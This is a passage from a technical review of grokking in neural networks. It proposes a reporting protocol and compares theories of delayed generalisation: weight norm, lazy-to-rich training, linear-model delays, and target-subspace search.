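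Ootani's main safeguard was to require 70% test accuracy at two checks in a row. This may not be strict enough, because one of the smallest networks met it in the setting with a 43% limit. Successive checks use the same 30 entries and nearly the same weights, so a lucky score can easily repeat. The network may instead have used information that the calculation assumes it cannot use.

The study also reports that an earlier result, in which the grok rate rose and then fell as weight decay increased, did not reproduce in networks trained from scratch. Every run grokked at decays of 0.1 and 0.3, and Ootani attributes the missing fall to the change in training setup. But the earlier fall came at a decay of 1, and the new experiments stopped at 0.3, so they do not show whether the fall would have reappeared.

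Ootani recommends treating grokking as a rate, recording failures as censored, and plotting the share of runs that have grokked by each epoch. Twelve seeds still leave the rate uncertain, because even if all 12 runs grok, the Wilson interval (a standard 95% range for a proportion) extends down to about 76%.

### A reporting protocol

The following steps combine the recommendations of these studies with remedies for the problems above.

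1. State the task, the number of training examples and their share of the table. Describe the network, including its normalisation and initial weight size, and give the loss and batch size.
2. Give the optimiser's learning rate, ε and weight decay. Say whether it shrinks the weights directly or adds the decay to the gradient, because the same number has different effects in the two cases.
3. State the precision of the network and of the loss calculation separately. Record the device, thread count and software versions.
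4. Use separate seeds for the data split and the initial weights, and vary both.
5. Report the number of successes and an interval. By the Wilson method, 7 successes in 10 runs give a range of 40% to 89%, and 70 in 100 give 60% to 78%.
6. Compare two settings on the same seeds, and report how many seeds changed outcome in each direction.
7. Choose the accuracy threshold and the minimum delay before training. Report the first success, the start of lasting success and the final accuracy.
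8. State when training stopped and how often the checks took place. Describe a failure as "not by step N", and train some of the failed runs for several times longer.
9. Plot loss as well as accuracy, and include a version with a linear time axis.

Accuracy curves alone often cannot identify a variant, so each needs a further check.

| Pattern | What it can be mistaken for | Check |
|---|---|---|
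| Grokking | Ordinary learning with a small gap | Measure the delay from the step at which the network fits its training set |
| Semi-grokking | A slow rise that has not finished | Train for several times longer |
| Semi-grokking | Memorisation that treats (a, b) and (b, a) alike | Test only pairs whose mirror image is also absent from training |
| Ungrokking | Anti-grokking | Continue a copy of the network on the full dataset for the same number of steps |
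| Anti-grokking | A brief dip in test accuracy | Continue training and check often |
| Joint collapse | Anti-grokking | Record training accuracy at every step |

For either kind of collapse, restarting from an earlier checkpoint with an accurately computed loss shows whether rounding in the loss is responsible.

The two-layer spherical networks show why these checks are needed. After only 50,000 epochs without weight decay, five of them ended with perfect training accuracy but test accuracy at or below 95%. This looks like anti-grokking. Softmax collapse in 32-bit arithmetic cannot explain it, because these networks keep every logit between −10 and 10. The margin over 112 wrong answers therefore cannot exceed 20 − ln 112, or 15.3, which is below the 16.6 needed for collapse. Continuing these five runs would show whether the networks had lost the general rule or their test accuracy had only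 dipped temporarily.

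## Which theories of generalisation do these conditions support?

On arithmetic tasks, the evidence best supports the view that the grokking delay is the time a network takes to form the right internal features. Weight decay often determines how long this takes, but networks can grok without it, and even while their weight norm rises. Linear models also generalise late without learning any features, so a delayed rise in test accuracy is not enough to identify its cause. No theory explains every variant, and almost none is consistent with anti-grokking.

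### Turning the delay up and down

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, argue that a grokking network first fits its training set in the lazy regime and learns features only later. To test this, they multiply the network's output by a constant α. They also subtract the starting output, so that a large α doesn't make training unstable:

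f̃(x, θ) = α [f(x, θ) − f(x, θ₀)]

They divide the learning rate by α², which keeps the early pace of training the same for every α.

A model with one weight shows why α controls laziness. Let f = w², start w at 1, and let the target output be 1. The scaled output is α(w² − 1), so w has to reach √(1 + 1/α). With α = 100, w ends at 1.005, and the sensitivity of f to w, which is 2w, changes by only 0.5%. With α = 0.1, w ends at 3.3 and the sensitivity more than triples. In a network, these sensitivities are the features of the lazy approximation. A large α lets the network fit its data with almost unchanged features, and the features have to change more as α shrinks.

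In the main task, a two-layer network learned a quadratic function of D inputs by plain gradient descent without weight decay. The network's initial features favour linear functions, so a lazy network needs on the order of D² examples to generalise, while one that learns features needs on the order of D. With a training set between these two sizes, a lazy fit does badly on the test set even though there are enough data for the network to generalise later. As the theory predicts, a larger α lengthened the delay before generalisation and a small α removed it. The weight norm rose as the network generalised.

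The fit between the initial features and the task mattered too. Kumar and colleagues replaced the labels with patterns ranked by how easily the initial features could express them. The network learned the first pattern at once, grokked the 70th, and never generalised on the 100th.

Modular addition gave a similar result, but the evidence is weaker. A two-layer network trained on addition modulo 23, with squared error and no weight decay, fitted its training set by about epoch 2,000 and generalised at around epoch 3,000 to 4,000. The norm rose here too. But the training set was 90% of the table, leaving only about 53 pairs for testing. A network that had only learned to give (a, b) and (b, a) the same answer would get about 86% of these right, so the evidence that this network learned to add comes from roughly seven pairs.

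The output scale also controlled the delay on MNIST, without any change in the initial weights, and in the standard modulo-113 transformer. In the transformer, it traded off against weight decay:

| Output scale α | Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Long delay |
| 0.5 | 5 | No delay |
| 1.4 | 5 | The delay returns |

On this account, weight decay speeds up grokking because it shrinks every weight regardless of its role and so soon pushes the network out of the lazy regime. Large initial weights delay generalisation because they make the network lazy. In a two-layer network, multiplying the initial weights by σ multiplies the output by about σ², and Kumar and colleagues found that σ²α governed both how far the weights moved and the final test loss. *Position* (2025) adds other ways to leave the lazy regime, such as enlarging the targets or shrinking the inputs.

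The transformer does not fit the theory completely, because it departed from its linear approximation soon after training began yet still grokked. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the move from lazy to rich training is sufficient but not necessary for delayed feature learning.

### What remains of the weight-norm account

If grokking requires the weight norm to fall, it should not occur while the norm rises. Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, tried to force such a case on 1,000 MNIST images, with initial weights eight times the usual size. The modified loss was

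L′ = L − δ Σw²

which rewards large weights. With δ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, a value found by manual search, the network grokked while its norm kept rising.

Other authors describe this as grokking under negative weight decay. That is roughly right, although the listed settings also include an ordinary AdamW decay of 0.01. The extra term's gradient for a weight w is only −4 × 10⁻¹⁰w, but Adam magnifies it. Once the other gradients are smaller still, and if Adam's ε has its usual value of 10⁻⁸, the term makes the weight grow at each step by 4% of the learning rate times w. Decay removes only 1% of the same quantity, so the weight grows overall.

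Golechha does not report a run with zero weight decay, so the evidence for grokking without any decay comes from other work, including Kumar and colleagues' networks and Singh and colleagues' distilled student models. Golechha's single setting, found by search, shows that grokking does not require a falling weight norm. It does not establish the broader conclusion that weight norms do not cause grokking, because the norm may still control the timing in other set-ups.

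Golechha proposes "absolute weight entropy", −Σ|w| log |w|, as one alternative measure, but it also has a flaw. It fell sharply during generalisation whether the norm was falling or rising. But each term is largest when |w| is about 0.37, so the total falls when weights near that size either grow or shrink. The measure may therefore reflect little more than changes in weight size.

Many networks fail to grok without weight decay. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without regularisation, and *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) reports the same for networks that learn modular addition and multiplication together. These networks generalised on addition after about 13,300 steps with a weight decay of 1, and after about 98,000 with 0.1. With no decay, none of the three seeds generalised. These experiments used AdamW, whereas Kumar and colleagues' clearest examples of grokking without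 decay used plain gradient descent and squared error, with which softmax collapse cannot occur. Prieto and colleagues argue that weight decay's main role is to prevent rounding errors and runaway logits.

Within one set-up, the norm is still a good guide to when a network groks. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* reports that with a weight decay of 3, the norm at the moment of grokking stayed between 48.7 and 49.1 over a tenfold range of learning rates, although the time to grok varied sevenfold. This critical norm was higher with weaker decay, at 55 for a decay of 1 and 63 for a decay of 0.3. A fixed zone of good norms would not move with the decay, so the critical norm looks more like a level that decay helps to set than a property of the task.

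The weight-norm and lazy-to-rich accounts also overlap when decay is present. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) derives a fast phase, in which the network reaches the lazy solution, and a slow phase, in which it keeps fitting the training data while moving towards a solution with smaller weights. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) gives a small example, in which a model that predicts w₁a + w₂b trains only on 1 + 1 = 2. Any weights that sum to 2 fit this example, including (3, −1), which gives 1 for 2 + 5. Decay then shrinks the weights to about (1, 1) while keeping their sum at about 2. The model now adds correctly, because addition happens to be the rule with the smallest weights that fit.

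Experiments that hold the norm steady can separate its effect from those of other changes. Truong and colleagues held it steady and attribute the delay to a fall in spectral entropy, a measure of how evenly a network spreads its activity over different directions, rather than to norm growth.

### Delay in linear models

Ridge regression is not the only linear model that generalises late without learning features. Levi and colleagues solved the case of a linear student trained by gradient descent to imitate a linear teacher. Let r be the number of inputs divided by the number of training examples. The student's error splits into independent directions, and for each one ν measures how much the training inputs vary along it. Without weight decay,

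training loss ≈ average of ν e^(−4ηνt)

test loss ≈ average of e^(−4ηνt)

where η is the learning rate and t the number of steps. Directions with a small ν cause the delay. An error there barely affects the training loss, so gradient descent corrects it slowly, but it counts in full on new inputs. When r is below 1, the smallest ν is about (1 − √r)², and the delay is approximately

ln[1/(1 − √r)] / [2η(1 − √r)²]

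With η = 0.01, this gives a delay of 41 steps at r = 0.1 and about 56,000 at r = 0.9. The delay becomes infinite at r = 1, where there are just enough examples to determine the weights. Above r = 1, the training examples do not vary at all in some directions, and the test loss never falls below 1 − 1/r. With 1,001 inputs per 1,000 examples, and an answer counted as correct when its squared error is below 0.001, test accuracy would stop at about 68%, which would look like semi-grokking.

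*Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai) reports a similar critical point in classification. The two classes differ along one axis, and the other d directions contain only noise. When the number of training examples, N, is large and d/N is above ½, some combination of the noise directions almost certainly separates the classes perfectly. The classifier then keeps relying on noise, and its test accuracy stays below 100%. Below ½ no such combination exists, so the classifier eventually learns to ignore the noise. Just below ½, some combination almost separates the classes, and the classifier can stay close to it for arbitrarily long. In simulations with 40,000 examples, marked grokking appeared only near this point, again without weight decay.

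Irrelevant inputs can lengthen the delay before a model generalises. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) deliberately lengthens it by adding spurious dimensions to the inputs. It also reports grokking in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that does not use a neural network.

In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob add a small but perfectly reliable feature to a set of noise features. Their model multiplies the reliable feature by two trainable weights, so the feature's influence grows in proportion to its current strength, which makes it slow at first. Meanwhile, the model quickly fits the labels using the noise features. With 400 examples and 360 noise features, the model grokked without weight decay. When the number of noise features was closer to 400, generalisation was delayed further because the noise weights were slow to disappear even after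 the model had learned the reliable feature.

Decay could also do harm. With a decay of λ, the influence of the reliable feature, which should be 1, settles at

1 − λ/(εq)

or at zero if this is negative. Here q is the share of the labels' variation that the noise features cannot fit, about 1 − 360/400 = 0.1. With ε = 0.01, a decay of 0.001 removes the reliable feature altogether, and the model did not grok in that experiment. Because the model multiplies two of its weights together, it is linear in its inputs but not in its weights. It sits between the purely linear cases and a network that learns features.

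*On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) returns to a truly linear classifier, this time with classes that are always a fixed distance apart, so no critical point is nearby. The delay comes from the bias, a constant that the classifier adds to its output. The best boundary passes through the origin, but an uneven set of examples near the boundary can pull the bias away from zero. The boundary's distance from the origin is |b|/‖w‖, where b is the bias and ‖w‖ is the weight norm. The bias settles at a constant, while the norm grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps. Halving the distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from 1,000 to a million. One of the two test sets came from a different distribution than the training data, which is a looser standard than in most work on grokking.

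### Is a late threshold crossing the same phenomenon?

Kumar and colleagues re-examined the student–teacher task that Liu, Michaud and Tegmark used, and showed that accuracy thresholds can be misleading. The same run appeared to grok when accuracy was measured with some error limits but not with others, although the training and test losses fell together throughout. The apparent delay in such a run comes from the choice of limit and needs no other explanation.

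The linear classifiers are harder to dismiss because they choose between two classes, so their accuracy doesn't depend on an adjustable error limit. Their test accuracy lags behind their training accuracy, and when the lag is long enough, they meet this report's definition of grokking. They show that a delay requires only that something important for new examples changes slowly and has little effect on the training examples.

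Feature learning is still necessary in modular addition when training data is limited. Mohamadi and colleagues proved that a network with fixed features needs at least a constant fraction of the addition table to reach a low squared error, so a network that reaches it with less data must have changed its features. Linear models and modular-addition networks can therefore produce the same accuracy curve by different processes.

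### Progress while test accuracy is flat

If networks on arithmetic tasks build features during the delay, the features should be detectable before test accuracy rises. Nanda and colleagues looked for them using the trigonometric rule that they had identified in their modulo-113 transformer. They tracked two quantities:

- **Restricted loss.** They removed every frequency except the five that the finished network used, then measured the loss. If it falls, the rule is becoming usable.
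- **Excluded loss.** They removed only those five frequencies. If the network can still fit its training pairs, it is relying on memorisation.

Nanda and colleagues tracked two measures, restricted loss and excluded loss, and both changed steadily before test accuracy jumped. They call the stages before the jump memorisation and circuit formation, and they call the stage when it happens cleanup.

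The evidence that the trained network relies on the rule is strong. Five cosine waves explained 95% of the variation in its logits, and replacing the logits with those waves lowered the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance. But these measures depend on hindsight, because the researchers identified the frequencies from the finished network.

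Steady progress is evidence against the idea that a network wanders at random among solutions that fit the training data until it finds one that generalises. Bertolotti and Cazzola call this idea "stumbling in the dark" and summarise evidence against it from Barak and colleagues, who studied sparse parity, the task of telling whether a few unidentified bits in a string contain an odd number of ones. Barak and colleagues found no starting weights or order of training batches that led to much faster learning. Running several copies at once did not help either, although the first of ten copies should succeed about ten times sooner than a single one if success were a matter of chance at each step. They also found an internal measure that improved while performance was flat.

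### Starting in the right subspace

Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, calculated before training what solution their network would reach, whereas Nanda and colleagues identified their network's solution only after training. In the main task, the network learned to compose permutations of five objects, training on 40% of the 14,400 entries in the composition table. It had one hidden layer and was trained using full-batch AdamW with weight decay.

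The network receives each of the 120 permutations as a separate symbol, so every coordinate of its embedding is a list of 120 numbers. Group theory divides the space of such lists into blocks that stay separate when the permutations are relabelled in ways that preserve the task. In modular addition, a block contains the sine and cosine of one frequency, so this approach generalises the trigonometric rule. The matrix that extracts a block is

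P = (d/|G|) Σ χ(g) L_g

where |G| is the number of permutations, L_g relabels them by composing each with g, and d and the numbers χ(g) (its "character") describe the block. All of these come from the table itself.

A usable block must distinguish all the permutations. One block encodes only whether a permutation is even or odd, which limits accuracy to 1 in 60. The two smallest usable blocks have 16 dimensions each. Jeong and colleagues restricted the embeddings and output weights to one such block, which they call a target subspace, throughout training.

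The restricted network reached 95% test accuracy after a median of 150 steps, compared with 64,050 in ordinary training. It generalised before it finished fitting its training set, which happened at step 220. Without weight decay, it still took only 200 steps, while the ordinary network had not grokked by step 100,000. Other restrictions did not work as well.

| Space allowed for the embeddings | Dimensions | Best training accuracy | Best test accuracy |
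|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 120 | 100% | 100% |
| Target subspace | 16 | 100% | 100% |
| Random subspace | 16 | 14.0% | 0.8% |
| Main directions of a trained network | 16 | 100% | 96.9% |
| Half of the target subspace | 8 | 35.7% | 23.4% |

On its own, the 150-step result shows that a network generalises quickly when it starts with most of the solution. Two further experiments test the delay more directly. In one, Jeong and colleagues rotated the initial embeddings part of the way towards the target subspace. The time to grok fell by more than two orders of magnitude as the embeddings started closer to that subspace. A curve fitted only to these runs predicted 63,158 steps for an ordinary start, within 1.4% of the actual median. Rotating towards a random subspace had no effect. The weight norm cannot explain this difference, since the rotations left it unchanged.

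In the other experiment, they paused ordinary runs at step 5,000, rotated the embeddings and resumed training. Rotating the embeddings towards the target subspace made the networks generalise 2.4 times sooner, while an equally large rotation in a random direction made them generalise only 1.1 times sooner. The position of the embeddings therefore affects when the networks generalise and is not merely a by-product of generalisation.

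"Search" may be a confusing name for this process, because the process is not random. Increasing the power of the gradient noise a hundredfold changed the delay by only 10%. The spread between seeds also fits this. The fastest of 20 runs took 27,600 steps, and the median was 64,050. If grokking were equally likely at every step, that median would put the fastest run at about step 4,600 on average.

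Ordinary networks also moved towards the target subspace unaided. At the end of training, the subspace held a median of 90.5% of the embeddings' squared norm, compared with 13.3% expected by chance. But eight of the 20 runs settled at 33–57% and still generalised fully, so a network can generalise without moving completely into the subspace, as long as its component there is strong enough.

The theory also does not predict how long the move takes. With small batches or a different optimiser, the network memorised and generalised at almost the same time, although restricting it to the target subspace still made it generalise much sooner. The delay therefore depends on both how fast a network memorises and how fast it finds the features. The method applies only to tasks with a known group structure, so it cannot identify a target subspace for images or text.

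### The theories against the observations

In the table, "predicted" means the pattern follows from the theory, and "compatible" means the theory can accommodate the pattern with further assumptions. The weight decay column covers networks that grok without it.

In the circuit-efficiency theory, weight decay favours whichever solution needs smaller weights, so the theory makes no definite prediction without decay. Under the weight-norm account, a norm far above the good range should harm test accuracy. This account can therefore accommodate anti-grokking in Prakash and Martin's main experiment, where the norm kept growing during training on MNIST without decay. Levi and colleagues' model cannot explain anti-grokking, because its test loss only falls. The MNIST experiment also rules out softmax rounding as a general cause, because it did not use softmax. The spectral measures that Prakash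 and Martin use have no row in the table because they detect anti-grokking but do not yet explain it.

| Theory | Data threshold | Larger initial weights lengthen the delay | Grokking without decay | Semi-grokking | Anti-grokking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling weight norm | Compatible | Predicted | Contradicted | Silent | Compatible |
| Circuit efficiency | Predicted | Silent | Silent | Predicted | Silent |
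| Lazy-to-rich transition | Predicted | Predicted | Predicted | Silent | Silent |
| Slow directions in linear regression | Predicted | Predicted | Predicted | Compatible | Contradicted |
| Softmax rounding | Silent | Compatible | Predicted, if the loss is accurate | Compatible | Contradicted |
| Search for a target subspace | Silent | Silent | Compatible | Compatible | Silent |
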